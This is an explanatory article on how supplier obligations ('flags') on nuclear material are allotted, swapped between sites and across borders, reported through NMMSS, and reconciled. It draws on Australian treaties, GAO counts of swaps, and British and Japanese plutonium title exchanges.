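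The treaty with China extends the flag to "all generations" of material that irradiation produces, and assigns new plutonium according to the flagged share of the irradiated material. Suppose a plant separates the 1.2 kg of plutonium and mixes it with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel. If plutonium makes up 8% of the fuel, the plant will have 15 kg of fuel containing 13.8 kg of uranium. If that uranium is unflagged, the only flagged material is 0.48 kg of plutonium, so Australia's flag would cover only 3.2% of the plutonium formed in this second round. If the uranium comes from the tails of the original enrichment run, 40% of it is flagged, and the share stays at 40%. The flag on the tails therefore determines how much of the later plutonium Australia has a say over, even though it looked like a formality at the enrichment plant.

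In most countries the flagged plutonium has stayed inside spent fuel. ASNO counted 11.1 tonnes of separated Australian-flagged plutonium at the end of 2023, all of it in the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom.

### Which kilograms carry the flag

Suppose the fabricator divides the 108.5 kg into ten equal lots of fuel. There are two ways to place the Australian flag, and both keep the total at 43.4 kg. With proportional allotment, 40% of every lot is flagged. With operator choice, the utility or the plant chooses four lots to flag entirely, and the other six have no Australian flag.

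Under proportional allotment, all ten lots contain some flagged uranium, so the utility needs Australia's consent to reprocess any of them or send any of them to a third country. It cannot keep one lot free of flagged uranium for a purpose that Australia might refuse. Proportional allotment also spreads flags to companies that never bought flagged uranium. Suppose the original feed came from two utilities, one delivering the 400 kg of flagged uranium and the other the 600 kg of unflagged. If the enrichment plant gave both of them product that was 40% flagged, the second utility would receive 26 kg of Australian-flagged uranium that it had not bought, and the first would be rid of the same amount. After several rounds of processing, most uranium on the market would contain small amounts under many different flags.

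Operator choice avoids this and is the normal practice within a site. The World Nuclear Association describes material inside one material balance area as fully fungible, as long as it belongs to one category and the enrichments are close enough. The operator can match each customer's product to the flags on that customer's feed, and can gather scattered flags together. Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* gives the example of a utility with several partly Australian-flagged fuel elements, which assigns all the flagged uranium to one element to simplify its records. Utilities also have reason to do this because reprocessing companies ask for fuel bundles that carry only one set of obligations.

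The operator cannot move the flag from product to tails, because these belong to different categories. In the worked example, the tails also contain too little uranium-235 to carry the whole flag. The flagged feed contained 2.844 kg of uranium-235, and all 891.5 kg of tails contain only 2.229 kg. The flag is therefore divided between the streams in proportion, and the operator can choose only within a stream.

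That freedom still affects what the supplier controls. Australia's consent rights apply to four of the ten lots, and the utility decides which four. It can send the other six for reprocessing without asking Australia, although it may still need consent from Euratom or another government. Fuel removed from the reactor early contains less plutonium, but a higher proportion of it is plutonium-239. An operator that wanted such plutonium free of Australian conditions could take unflagged lots out early and leave the flagged ones in. With proportional allotment, Australia's flag would cover 40% of the plutonium in every lot, whenever it came out. In a state without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors would still monitor the unflagged lots.

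A 1988 dispute showed how exchanging obligations can affect a consent right. The German magazine Der Spiegel alleged that Euratom and Nukem, a German nuclear company, had evaded Australia's requirement of consent for enrichment above 20%. John Kerin, Australia's minister for primary industries and energy, replied that the uranium in question was under American safeguards after an exchange of obligations, and that an equivalent quantity had remained under Australian ones. The exchange had taken place wholly within Euratom, and he said that it met the conditions of Australia's agreement. If his account was right, nobody had broken the rules, but Australia's consent right applied to a quantity of uranium rather than a particular batch, and the holders could choose which uranium made up that quantity.

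Friends of the Earth Sydney claimed more broadly that atoms of Australian uranium could and did enter the French and British weapons programmes through the pool of material in Euratom. Government authorities rejected this claim. The parliamentary account concluded that a good deal more evidence would be needed to treat equivalence as a loophole into military programmes and abandon it. Part of the disagreement is about what Australia had been promised. Under equivalence, Australia is assured that a quantity of material equal to its own stays in peaceful use. That assurance could hold even if some of the original atoms ended up in a warhead, so to show that a government had broken it, a critic would have to find that the flagged quantity was missing or that its holder had reduced its quality.

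### Conversion in China

In one case under Australia's treaty with China, the flag moves to uranium that may never have been mixed with the original. The treaty took effect on 3 February 2007, according to DFAT's list of agreements. IAEA safeguards in China apply only at facilities China has listed, but Australia requires them on its uranium, which arrives as concentrate and has to go through a conversion plant first.

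Annex B of the treaty handles this step by substitution. If a ship delivers concentrate containing 400 kg of Australian uranium, China replaces it in the accounts with "an equivalent quantity of converted natural uranium" in the form of UF6. The Australian flag then covers 400 kg of uranium in the UF6. From that point China may process and use the flagged material only at facilities that the two governments have agreed on and that are on China's list for the IAEA. Annex B lists the types of facility: enrichment plants, plants that convert uranium to the oxide used in fuel, fuel fabrication plants, reactors, development and demonstration projects, storage sites and "others".

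That list does not name plants that make UF6. China probably converts the concentrate at a plant outside safeguards, which is probably why the two governments wrote the substitution rule. But the treaty does not state this outright, and a conversion plant could in principle come under "others".

Substitution goes further than ordinary equivalence because the material that takes over the flag may contain none of the originally flagged atoms. When an enrichment plant mixes flagged feed with other feed, the output that takes over the flag probably contains some of them. With substitution, China could have made the UF6 it designates from Chinese ore, at another site, before the Australian ship arrived. The Australian concentrate would then lose its flag, and China could use it for anything, including weapons, without breaking the treaty. Australian conditions and IAEA safeguards would instead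 apply to 400 kg of uranium from elsewhere. Both quantities are natural uranium, so the substitution stays within one category, as required, and UF6 is one step closer to fuel than concentrate.

Australia's assurance therefore depends on when the exchange happens. If China designates the UF6 when the concentrate arrives, safeguarded material carries the flag throughout. If it waits until the conversion plant has finished, flagged concentrate may sit for months at a plant that IAEA inspectors do not visit, and Australia has to rely on Chinese records for that period. Article IX of the treaty requires safeguards on all flagged material in China, which suggests an early exchange, but Annex B refers to the material "following conversion", which suggests a later one. The treaty leaves the procedures to the confidential administrative arrangement, so outsiders cannot check the timing or how the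 two sides treat uranium lost in processing. If the plant lost 1% of the 400 kg, the flag would cover either 400 kg or 396 kg, depending on who bears the loss.

Plutonium gets stricter treatment. Australia has agreed to give China long-term consent to reprocess spent fuel containing AONM, but only once China's plans are advanced enough for it to name the facilities. Reprocessing the fuel and storing and using the separated plutonium must all take place under IAEA safeguards. ASNO's figures for the end of 2023 list China among the holders of Australian-flagged plutonium in irradiated fuel, but not among the holders of separated plutonium. Annex B allows substitution only for ore concentrate, so China could not use it to send flagged spent fuel through a reprocessing plant outside safeguards.

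## Exchanging flags between two sites in one country

Under the treaty with China, an Australian flag can move from newly arrived concentrate to uranium that China already has. Operators in the United States and Europe move flags between plants for commercial reasons, and US operators do so dozens of times a year. In an obligation exchange, or flag swap, one plant removes a flag from its accounts and another plant adds it, but no uranium moves. The exchange counts as internal if both plants are in the same country, or if both are in the European Union, which the Euratom Treaty treats as a single jurisdiction.

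### Four kinds of swap

Uranium owners can exchange flags and other things without moving any uranium. Suppose a utility owns ten tonnes of natural uranium, as UF6, at a conversion plant. It came from a Canadian mine and carries a Canadian flag. A second utility owns ten tonnes of UF6 at an enrichment plant in the same country, which came from Namibia and has no flag. The table applies the World Nuclear Association's definitions of the four swaps to this case.

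| What the first utility holds | Where it is | Where it was mined | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any swap | Conversion plant | Canada | Canadian |
| After an ownership swap | Enrichment plant | Namibia | None |
| After an obligation swap | Conversion plant | Canada | None |
| After a location swap | Enrichment plant | Canada | Canadian |
| After an origin swap | Conversion plant | Namibia | Canadian |

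An ownership swap has the same effect as two matching sales. The first utility might want one because it has a contract with the enrichment plant and would otherwise have to ship its uranium there. In an obligation swap, the first utility keeps its own uranium, but the Canadian flag moves to the second utility's batch.

A location swap combines the two. The first utility takes over the batch at the enrichment plant and the Canadian flag moves to that batch, so the utility ends up with the same kind of uranium in a more convenient place. This works only if both batches were mined in the same country. In the example, the second batch would have to be Canadian uranium that had lost its flag, perhaps in an earlier swap.

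Authorities generally do not allow origin swaps, because the records would then misstate where the uranium came from. Two utilities with batches at the same site can still get the result in the last row of the table. They first swap ownership, which gives the first utility the Namibian uranium, and then swap flags, which puts the Canadian flag on it. The records remain true because the utility does own uranium from Namibia. Trade rules can cover such swaps. When the association wrote in 2015, the Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees nuclear fuel contracts in the EU, counted Russian uranium acquired through a swap against the same limits as uranium bought directly from Russia.

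Owners can also lend uranium. The borrower pays interest on its market value and later returns an equivalent amount, and the lender saves the cost of storing it. If the returned uranium has a different flag or origin, the association calls the deal a loan-exchange. It resembles an ownership swap with months or years between the two transfers.

### Filing a swap in the United States

GAO gives an example of a swap involving 25 grams of low-enriched uranium. Facility A holds 150 grams, of which 50 are flagged. Facility B holds 100 grams, of which 50 are flagged. After they exchange flags on 25 grams, A has 25 flagged grams and 125 unflagged, and B has 75 flagged and 25 unflagged. Each facility still has as much uranium as before, and the two together still have 100 flagged grams. Trucking 25 flagged grams to B and 25 unflagged grams to A would have had the same result. They could have exchanged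 at most 50 grams this way, because A had only 50 flagged grams and B had only 50 unflagged grams.

Commercial swaps are much larger. *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*, a training presentation by Hembree and Beacom for the American ledger, NMMSS, gives an example with two flags. Site F08 gives up an Australian flag on 500,000 grams of enriched uranium, which contain 20,000 grams of uranium-235, and a Canadian flag on 75,000 grams, which contain 3,000 grams of uranium-235. Both lots are therefore enriched to 4%. Site F10 takes on both flags.

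Each site first checks its own records. F08 is called the "shipper", although it ships no material, and must have at least the flagged quantities it is giving up. F10 is the "receiver" and must have enough unflagged uranium of the same type to take on the flags. Here it needs 575 kg of unflagged enriched uranium containing 23 kg of uranium-235.

F08 then submits Form 741, which American sites also use to report physical shipments. F08 enters the code X to show that flags are moving but material is not. *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports*, a 2020 guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tells the shipper to enter a separate line for each flag, with the flag's code, the type of material, and the weights of uranium and uranium-235. F08's form therefore has one line for code 31 (Australia) and another for code 32 (Canada). For a physical shipment, F08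 would also list each batch with its name and chemical form, but the guide tells sites to leave that part empty for a swap.

F08 must file by the close of business on the next working day. The swap in the example was on Friday 1 June 2012, so the deadline would have been Monday 4 June. F10 has ten days, in this case until 11 June, to file its own Form 741 with the code Y to accept the flags. A copy of the federal regulation that CustomsMobile last checked in February 2026 still has both deadlines. If F08 files promptly and F10 waits, the Australian total in NMMSS may be 500 kg too low for a week.

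NMMSS then compares the two forms. The flag codes, material type, weights and date should all be the same. If they are, F08's balances of Australian and Canadian material go down and F10's go up. Suppose F08 began with 800 kg of uranium and F10 with 1,000 kg, all enriched to 4%. The swap would change their books as follows:

| Kilograms of uranium | F08 before | F08 after | F10 before | F10 after |
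|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian flag | 600 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Canadian flag | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| No flag | 100 | 675 | 1,000 | 425 |
| Total | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Neither site files an entry for the unflagged uranium that F08 gains. The gain can be worked out from the other entries, because F08's total stock is unchanged and 575 kg less of it is flagged. The national totals stay at 600 kg for Australia and 100 kg for Canada. The annual reports that the United States sends to the two governments give only national totals, so this swap would not change them.

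Matching forms show that both sites reported the same swap, but not that F08 had the flags or that F10 had the unflagged uranium. A site that swaps more than it holds ends up with a negative obligation balance. Hembree and Beacom list an automatic check for shortfalls only as a possible improvement to NMMSS.

The swap also becomes awkward if the two sites' uranium differs in enrichment. Suppose F10's 1,000 kg were at 4.5% and contained 45 kg of uranium-235. After accepting flags on 575 kg of uranium and 23 kg of uranium-235, F10 would have 425 kg of unflagged uranium on its books, containing 22 kg of uranium-235. That is an enrichment of 5.2%, and F10 has no such uranium. It could avoid this by putting the flags on 511 kg, which contains 23 kg of uranium-235 at 4.5%, but then its form would not match F08's.

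Hembree and Beacom therefore require the two batches to have the same quantity, isotopic composition and chemical form, and say that sites must be able to link flags to physical batches. NMMSS cannot check all of this from the forms. F10's form repeats F08's weights, so it does not show the enrichment of F10's own uranium, and the chemical form is left blank. Checking those requirements depends on the sites' own records.

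### Which swaps need approval first

In the United States, two commercial sites can exchange flags on natural uranium, or on enriched uranium of identical enrichment, without advance approval, and they report the swap afterwards. The World Nuclear Association wrote in 2015 that there was no published American procedure for flag swaps, but the 2020 guide sets out rules for them. Under the guide, a site may exchange flags "consistent with the operator's commercial practices" if the quantities are equal and the materials are alike.

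The government must approve a swap in writing beforehand if it would move a flag from one type of material to another. For this purpose, the guide splits enriched uranium into four bands, the lowest of which ends at 5%. A swap between a commercial site and a Department of Energy site, such as a laboratory or a weapons plant, needs written approval from both the department and the NRC. According to the World Nuclear Association, officials consider swaps of plutonium, highly enriched uranium and uranium-233 individually.

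Irradiated material is normally excluded from flag swaps. Two fresh lots of UF6 enriched to 4% are interchangeable, but two spent fuel assemblies are not, because they differ in how much uranium-235 and plutonium they contain. In practice, an American operator has to make any swap before the fuel goes into the reactor. After that, the flag stays with the fuel and the plutonium that forms in it, unless the government agrees otherwise.

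The guide also has a code for reactor fuel made by diluting uranium from Soviet weapons, which the United States must track and report to Russia. Sites may not exchange that flag.

GAO found two swaps that broke the 5% limit, at 5.05% and 5.13%. Officials attributed this to rounding, since sites report enriched uranium to the nearest gram and both swaps involved small amounts. This is plausible, because a site with 4.9 grams of uranium-235 in 99 grams of uranium has an enrichment of 4.95% but would report 5 grams in 99, or 5.05%. Likewise, 1.9 grams in 39 would become 2 in 39, or 5.13%. The NMMSS staff told GAO that they would add an automatic check for swaps above 5%, and the 2020 guide asks sites to tell them when rounding pushes a swap into a different band.

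The guide also forbids swaps that move flags onto waste to free good material. The rule on material types would not prevent this by itself, because low-enriched uranium in contaminated scrap is the same type of material as low-enriched uranium ready for the fuel fabricator. Without a separate rule, a plant could move its Australian flags to the scrap and send the scrap for burial. The guide requires plants to assign flags to process waste by proportionality, so the waste carries only its share of them.

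The EU requires approval more often. An operator can move flags within one material balance area without permission. A swap between two areas needs prior approval from both the Euratom Supply Agency in Brussels, which looks at the contracts, and Euratom's safeguards directorate in Luxembourg. They check that the swap is economically or industrially justified, that the contracts are in order, that the enrichments are close enough and that the swap complies with the EU's international undertakings. The swap must also not reduce the quantity of material under the strictest conditions. Any exchange of equal quantities meets this last requirement, but swapping flags between 100 kg of Australian-flagged uranium and 90 kg of unflagged uranium would not.

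### What the suppliers have agreed to

Operators do not need the supplier governments to approve each internal swap, because the United States, Canada and Australia have agreed to such swaps in advance in their treaties. Canada relies on Euratom's annual reports of Canadian-flagged stock to check that swaps in the EU have respected its conditions.

Australia sets three conditions for internal swaps, according to the World Nuclear Association:

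- The batches that trade flags must be equivalent.
- The companies must have an operational reason for the swap.
- The Australian flag must not end up on material of lower quality, for example on natural uranium instead of low-enriched uranium.

Australia can roughly check the first and third conditions from national totals. If a plant moved Australian flags from enriched to natural uranium, the total for one category would fall and the total for the other would rise. The second condition is harder to check because the totals are the same whatever the reason for a swap. Form 741 has no space for a reason, and GAO notes that NMMSS is not designed to track the purpose of an exchange. Most of the annual reports that the United States sends to its partners also omit the number of exchanges. Australia therefore has to trust the operators and the American authorities to apply its condition to swaps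 in the United States. In the EU, officials consider the justification before a swap between two areas goes ahead.

Australia's conditions also allow the flag to move to uranium from a country that Australia might not have chosen. In the 1988 dispute over enrichment in Germany, Der Spiegel also alleged that Euratom was laundering uranium from South Africa, then under apartheid, by swapping labels. According to Parliament of Australia, John Kerin, the responsible minister, replied that nothing prevented Euratom from buying South African or Namibian uranium and using it for exchanges within its own territory, as the agreement provided. On his reading, the agreement did not restrict the source of the uranium that took over the flag, so a utility could have held Australian uranium without the Australian flag while South African uranium carried it.

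### How many swaps there have been

GAO counted 817 flag swaps in the United States between 1 October 2003, when NMMSS began to record flags, and 30 November 2015, an average of between five and six a month. Commercial facilities with NRC licences made 802 of them, contractors at Department of Energy sites made 14, and a licensee that works for both the department and commercial customers made one. GAO identified only eight licensed facilities and two department sites that had made swaps, at a time when 169 American facilities held flagged material.

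Nearly all the swaps involved low-enriched or natural uranium, but two involved plutonium and two involved depleted uranium. In 99% of cases, one site had flagged material and the other had unflagged material, as in both worked examples above. Australian or Canadian flags accounted for 92% of the swaps. Another 5% involved flags from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China, Euratom or Japan, and the last 3% involved material with several governments' flags.

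The annual number of swaps rose from 65 in 2004 to a peak of 107 in 2007. It then fell unevenly to 70 in 2011, and kept falling to 66 in 2012, 51 in 2013, 38 in 2014, and 24 in the first eleven months of 2015. Centrus, the company that made the most swaps, told GAO that the 2007 peak came from higher demand for low-enriched uranium. Most reactors refuel every 18 months, so demand moves in cycles.

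Centrus gave two reasons for the later decline. Demand had fallen, and in May 2013 the company, then called USEC, had closed its enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, the only American source of newly enriched uranium without a flag. Everything enriched at the remaining plant, run by LES in New Mexico, carries a flag. Almost every swap needs unflagged material on one side, so a shortage of it would reduce the number of swaps sites could arrange. But the number had already fallen from 107 to 66 in the five years before the closure, so weaker demand or something else must explain that part of the decline. Some of the later decline may reflect the shrinking business of the company that had made the most swaps.

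The count gives the number of swaps but not their size, so the tonnage exchanged could have fallen by more or less than the number did. It also leaves out swaps between different customers' accounts at a single site, which sites do not report to NMMSS. One licensee told GAO that these happen frequently. GAO's figures, which end in 2015, appear to be the latest public count.

### Why operators swap flags

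GAO interviewed all eight licensees that had made swaps, and they most often cited customer demand for particular flags. A utility's contract may set the fuel's delivery date and flags years in advance. When delivery is due, the supplier may not yet have uranium with those flags.

For example, a fuel fabricator might owe a utility Canadian-flagged uranium in March, while its own Canadian-flagged uranium will not arrive until June. If another plant has Canadian-flagged uranium in stock, the two can swap flags, and the fabricator can deliver its previously unflagged uranium on time. It can then use the flags from its June shipment for a later customer. One licensee said that its facility "could not operate" without obligation exchanges.

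Many customers want uranium with as few flags as possible, or none. A site has to track each type of flag separately in its NMMSS reports, so a utility with uranium from four suppliers may have to keep several sets of balances instead of the one it would keep for unflagged uranium. The World Nuclear Association gives the example of a utility that does not have enough uranium with the same flag for a whole batch of fuel assemblies. The utility can exchange flags with other companies until the whole batch has the same flag.

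These swaps move flags from customers who find them a nuisance to customers who do not mind them. The total amount of material under the supplier's flag stays the same, but it may become concentrated at particular utilities. That probably matters little if all the utilities run civil power reactors under the same rules, but it would matter more if the customers who wanted unflagged uranium planned to use it in ways the supplier would have refused.

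The licensees also mentioned the cost and safety risk of transport. Without an exchange, two plants a thousand miles apart would have to send similar cylinders of uranium past each other on the road. The American authorities accept this reasoning and, according to Hembree and Beacom, generally approve an exchange if they would have allowed the physical transfer. The association goes further, arguing that governments should automatically approve any swap whose result the parties could have reached by trading ownership and shipping the uranium. It says that refusing such a swap would only add transport costs and would not help prevent proliferation. The argument is persuasive for two identical lots of fresh uranium, but weaker if transport would have been so expensive or conspicuous that nobody would have attempted it, since the swap then makes possible something that would not otherwise have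 happened.

The Department of Energy's contractors made 13 of their 14 swaps to help empty a vault that the department was closing at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. Some of the material in the vault carried foreign flags, so the contractors moved the flags to material at other facilities and could then relocate the vault's contents as unflagged material. They made the fourteenth swap to place flagged plutonium at a facility under IAEA safeguards at the department's Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Three of the commercial swaps, in 2014 and 2015, also had the government purpose of saving unflagged uranium for making tritium.

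## Exchanging flags across a border

A flag exchange between two plants in one country leaves the national totals that the supplier sees unchanged, but an exchange between plants in different countries changes both countries' totals, although no uranium has moved. Suppose an American fabricator holds 20 tonnes of enriched uranium with an Australian flag, and a Japanese utility holds 20 tonnes of the same enrichment with a Canadian flag. If they exchange flags, Australia has 20 tonnes less on its American account and 20 tonnes more on its Japanese one. Canada's accounts change by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

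Four governments have to agree to this. The United States has promised Australia to keep the 20 tonnes in peaceful use, and it cannot transfer that promise to Japan without Australia's consent. Japan has to accept Australian conditions on uranium that Australia did not sell to Japan. Australia has to accept a Japanese promise in place of an American one, and Canada has to accept the reverse. An internal swap leaves the same government bound, so suppliers can safely agree to it in advance.

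Swaps also leave a legal gap, because cooperation agreements mainly cover material that one partner has shipped to the other, and a swap involves no shipment. Australia and the United States dealt with this in *Exchange of Notes constituting an Agreement between the Government of Australia* (1991). Since 16 December 1991, their agreement has applied to any quantity that one side has agreed, at the other's request, to bring under it as part of an exchange. It stops applying to any quantity that they release in the same way.

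An American site needs more paperwork to exchange flags with a foreign facility than with a domestic one. Hembree and Beacom say that all parties must give permission, usually through the channels under the cooperation agreement, and that the Department of Energy or the NRC must approve. NMMSS generates an error for every exchange with a foreign facility, and the staff clear it only after that approval.

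### What each government asks

The United States considers a cross-border swap only if the owners cannot get what they want by exchanging ownership, which moves no flags, or by swapping flags within one country. If neither will do, officials apply five main criteria, according to the World Nuclear Association:

1. The swap must not reduce American non-proliferation controls on nuclear material.
2. It must not worsen the proliferation situation in a particular country or facilitate a transaction of proliferation concern.
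3. It must leave an equivalent quantity, with equivalent isotopic composition, under American controls.
4. It must be consistent with export licensing, with American commitments to other governments, and with the rules on "subsequent arrangements", which are further consents under an existing agreement, such as approval of a retransfer.
5. The United States would have approved the physical movement of the material.

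The last criterion prevents a site from using a book entry to move flags to a country where the uranium itself could not be sent, such as one that American law bars from receiving the shipment because it has no cooperation agreement. Officials can check equivalence from the weights and enrichments of the two batches. Deciding whether a swap would worsen the situation in a country takes political judgement, and the association complains that this part is "very general and open to interpretation".

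Canada also decides case by case, under a similar policy. Russia usually requires its consent if the Russian material is subject to a cooperation agreement with the country holding it.

The EU applies much the same criteria to cross-border swaps as to internal ones. But when a swap crosses a border, the effect of its rule against reducing the quantity of material under the strictest conditions depends on which material officials count. If a French plant passes an Australian flag on 20 tonnes to a plant in South Korea, the flag still covers 20 tonnes, but the EU's stock of Australian-flagged uranium is 20 tonnes smaller. The rule would block many swaps that send a strict flag abroad if it refers to stock in the EU, but very few if it refers to both batches together. The association does not explain which reading officials use.

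Britain has been outside Euratom's jurisdiction since the end of 2020, so a flag exchange between an English site and a French one is now international. Under the UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024), operators apply to the energy department and the nuclear regulator, which decide together and consult partner governments "as appropriate". The applicant must justify the exchange, for example by showing that it avoids a shipment, and give the owner, chemical form, enrichment, batch number, end use and any third-country flags for both batches, including the one in another country. For plutonium, the applicant must also declare the isotopic composition, because officials compare the "energetic ratio" of the two batches, presumably their relative value as fuel.

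### Australia's change of mind

Australia at first refused all cross-border flag exchanges. In the 1988 dispute over Nukem, Der Spiegel reported that Australia opposed "changing labels". According to Australian parliamentary records, Kerin answered that this policy applied to exchanges between jurisdictions, and that the German exchange had taken place within one.

The 1991 notes with the United States show that the policy had begun to change. Agreement with Euratom took lengthy negotiations. AustLII, a database of Australian law, lists the resulting exchange of notes as made in Brussels on 8 September 1993 and effective the same day. The notes set up a framework for deciding each case, rather than giving Euratom general consent, and defined the information that the parties had to submit.

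The association still described this as the procedure in 2015, but by then a newer treaty between Australia and Euratom had replaced the notes. A committee of the Australian parliament reviewed that treaty in 2011, and its report, *Agreement between the Government of Australia and the European Atomic Energy Community*, lists the 1993 notes among the documents that the treaty would replace. The procedure probably continues in some form in the confidential administrative arrangement.

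### When the kilograms match but the position worsens

A swap can satisfy the equivalence rule exactly and still leave one country less constrained. Suppose a utility in a nuclear-weapon state holds 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, with only an American flag. A utility in a state without nuclear weapons holds 10 tonnes at 4% with no flag. They propose to exchange flags.

The American flag covers 10 tonnes of uranium containing 400 kg of uranium-235 both before and after the swap. In the state without nuclear weapons, the swap gives the United States a right of consent over uranium that was already under IAEA safeguards. In the nuclear-weapon state, 10 tonnes are no longer covered by a promise of peaceful use, and IAEA safeguards, which are selective there, may not cover them either. The government could then enrich the uranium for weapons without breaking any promise to the United States.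 At 0.25% tails, the 10 tonnes would yield about 418 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

The test of whether the physical movement would have been approved might not catch this swap. To get the same result physically, the utilities would have to ship the flagged uranium to the state without nuclear weapons and ship the unflagged uranium back. The United States has consent rights only over the flagged shipment, and it would have good reason to approve it, since the uranium would be moving to a country with fuller safeguards. The other government would have to license the return shipment and might ask for a promise of peaceful use. An American official who considered only the flagged shipment would approve the swap under this test. To refuse it, the official would have to rely on one of the broader criteria, such as the one on worsening the situation in a particular country, whose wording the industry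 finds too vague.

### The industry's proposal

The World Nuclear Association wants governments to replace much of this discretion with published rules. It suggests that they refuse swaps that reduce the quantity or quality of material under the strictest obligations, and automatically approve any swap whose result could have been achieved by trading ownership and shipping the uranium.

The association's practical complaint is that case-by-case consent is slow and its outcome is hard to predict. A utility planning a reactor reload needs to know when its fuel will be available. The association says many possible swaps never took place because utilities would not arrange them without knowing whether or when consent would come. Because few companies applied, governments had little reason to simplify the procedure. This is plausible, but the association does not say how many swaps were lost this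 way.

The association's second rule is close to the American test of physical movement, but passing it would be enough for approval. In the American procedure, a swap that fails the test is refused, and one that passes must still meet the other criteria. In the example with the nuclear-weapon state, the quantity and quality of flagged uranium stay the same, so the association's first rule would not stop the swap. The second would approve it if officials found the two shipments acceptable. That would depend on how they judged the return shipment to the weapon state, so some of the discretion the association wants to remove would come back.

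The case for swaps is stronger between countries where all nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards. If a flag moved from a Japanese batch to an identical South Korean one, both batches would still be under safeguards and a peaceful-use promise. Suppliers could list such countries in advance, as the United States and Euratom already do for physical transfers, and keep individual review for the rest.

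Suppliers also have reason to be cautious about cross-border swaps. NMMSS can compare both sites' reports of a domestic swap, but plants in different countries report to different ledgers, so neither government can check from its own records that the other plant had enough material to cover the exchange. Even within the single American system, GAO found sites that had exchanged more material than they held.

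Flags on the same kind of material can also bring different protections. DFAT's *Australia-Euratom Nuclear Safeguards* describes how Australia handled plutonium that European plants had separated from Japanese fuel. In 1993 Australia consented to the return to Japan of plutonium that carried both Australian and American flags. In 1998 it agreed to extend this to the small share without an American flag, but only if that share travelled with plutonium that had one. The United States requires strict and very detailed transport security from Japan, and Australia wanted its plutonium to have the same protection. If a swap moved the American flag from plutonium about to be shipped to plutonium staying in a European store, the amount under each flag would stay the same, but the shipment could lose that protection.

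### Plutonium in Britain and France

The best-documented cross-border exchanges of nuclear material involve separated plutonium, and public statements describe them as trades in ownership. British and French plants had reprocessed spent fuel for foreign utilities and stored the plutonium. The utilities planned to use it in mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, but the British MOX plant at Sellafield closed. France still had a working MOX plant, so plutonium there was more useful to a utility with reactors ready to burn it.

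In July 2012, British ministers announced the first large deal in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 13th July 2012* (2012). The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for Britain's old nuclear sites, took title to about four tonnes of German-owned plutonium in Britain. The German utilities took title to plutonium in France, which the French company Areva made available. No plutonium crossed the Channel. Ministers expected the deal to reduce the total stock of separated plutonium in Europe, presumably because the German utilities could now burn theirs. World Nuclear News' *German plutonium stays in UK* reported that the financial benefits to the NDA would exceed the long-term cost of storing and managing the material.

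Four more trades followed in April 2013, according to a statement to Parliament by the energy minister Michael Fallon (*Management of overseas owned plutonium in the UK*). A further transfer took place in February 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UK takes ownership of Italian separated plutonium* (2025).

| Date | Plutonium in Britain | Previous owner | New owner | Type of deal |
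|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | About 4,000 kg | German utilities | NDA | Swap for title to plutonium in France |
| April 2013 | About 750 kg | German utilities | NDA | Series of swaps |
| April 2013 | About 650 kg | German utilities | Japanese utilities | Swap of ownership |
| April 2013 | About 1,850 kg | Set aside to repay plutonium loans to France | NDA | Transfer of title |
| April 2013 | About 350 kg | Dutch utility | NDA | Transfer of title |
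| February 2025 | About 1,580 kg | Italy | NDA | Transfer of title |

The Japanese side of the 650 kg swap was probably Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant and no longer needed the MOX fuel that France was making for it. TEPCO (2013) announced that it had exchanged about 430 kg of fissile plutonium in France for an equivalent amount that foreign utilities owned in Britain. This fits the 650 kg total, because about two thirds of the plutonium from ordinary power reactors is fissile, and 430 kg is 66% of 650 kg. TEPCO still owned as much plutonium as before, but it was now in Britain, which could not make it into fuel.

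The Euratom Supply Agency agreed to the 2012 and 2013 deals. TEPCO said the Japanese government and the other governments and regulators concerned had confirmed its swap raised no non-proliferation issue. None of these announcements mentions flags. If the parties traded only title, each batch kept its flags, and TEPCO took over whatever conditions came with the German plutonium. Britain and France were both under Euratom at the time, so even a flag exchange between them would have counted as internal.

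Japanese utilities have since planned a larger exchange among themselves. Shikoku Electric and Kyushu Electric, which have reactors that can use MOX fuel, were running low on plutonium in France but still had about 2.5 tonnes in Britain. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reported that companies without such reactors in operation would give them 2.5 tonnes in France for the same amount in Britain. Japan's national totals cannot show whether the exchange has happened, because every owner involved is Japanese. At the end of 2025, JAIF put those totals at about 21.7 tonnes in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France. There is little urgency, because FEPC's *プルトニウム利用計画* (2026), the Japanese power companies' plan for using their plutonium, schedules no plutonium use in Shikoku's and Kyushu's reactors over the next three years.

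### How rare cross-border flag swaps are

The World Nuclear Association called international flag swaps "very rare" in 2015 and wrote that companies had requested few of them, but GAO counted hundreds of swaps inside the United States. Australia's safeguards office told a parliamentary inquiry in the 1990s that it had received one application to exchange Australian-flagged material internationally, but that no such exchange had yet taken place.

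There appears to be no later public count. The procedures that the association blamed for the low numbers have changed little, and the 2024 British guidance still requires approval for each case, so these swaps are probably still uncommon. Britain's departure from Euratom may have added some, since exchanges between British and EU sites no longer count as internal.

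## Reporting, reconciling and finding errors

A supplier government learns what has happened to its flagged material from reports, and it can check those reports only against other records. In the United States, the records that build up over a year include the exporter's notices, the sites' reports of shipments and exchanges, a yearly inventory at each site, and a national total that the supplier government compares with its own books.

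### Matching shipments to notices

Suppose a Canadian company sells an American enrichment plant UF6 containing 20 tonnes of Australian uranium, which by then carries both an Australian and a Canadian flag. According to GAO, Canada notifies the American government in advance and sends a confirmation of shipment. The plant has ten days after the uranium arrives to report it on Form 741, where it should enter code 87, the code for Australia and Canada together.

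The NMMSS staff then pair the notice with the plant's report, a step Hembree calls "transit matching", and contact the plant if something is missing or different. They kept the notices as documents until January 2012, when they began recording them in NMMSS itself. The system also compares sites' reports with foreign export records that the United States obtains through the IAEA. Since the IAEA generally does not track who supplied the material, those records probably help find an unreported shipment but not a wrong flag.

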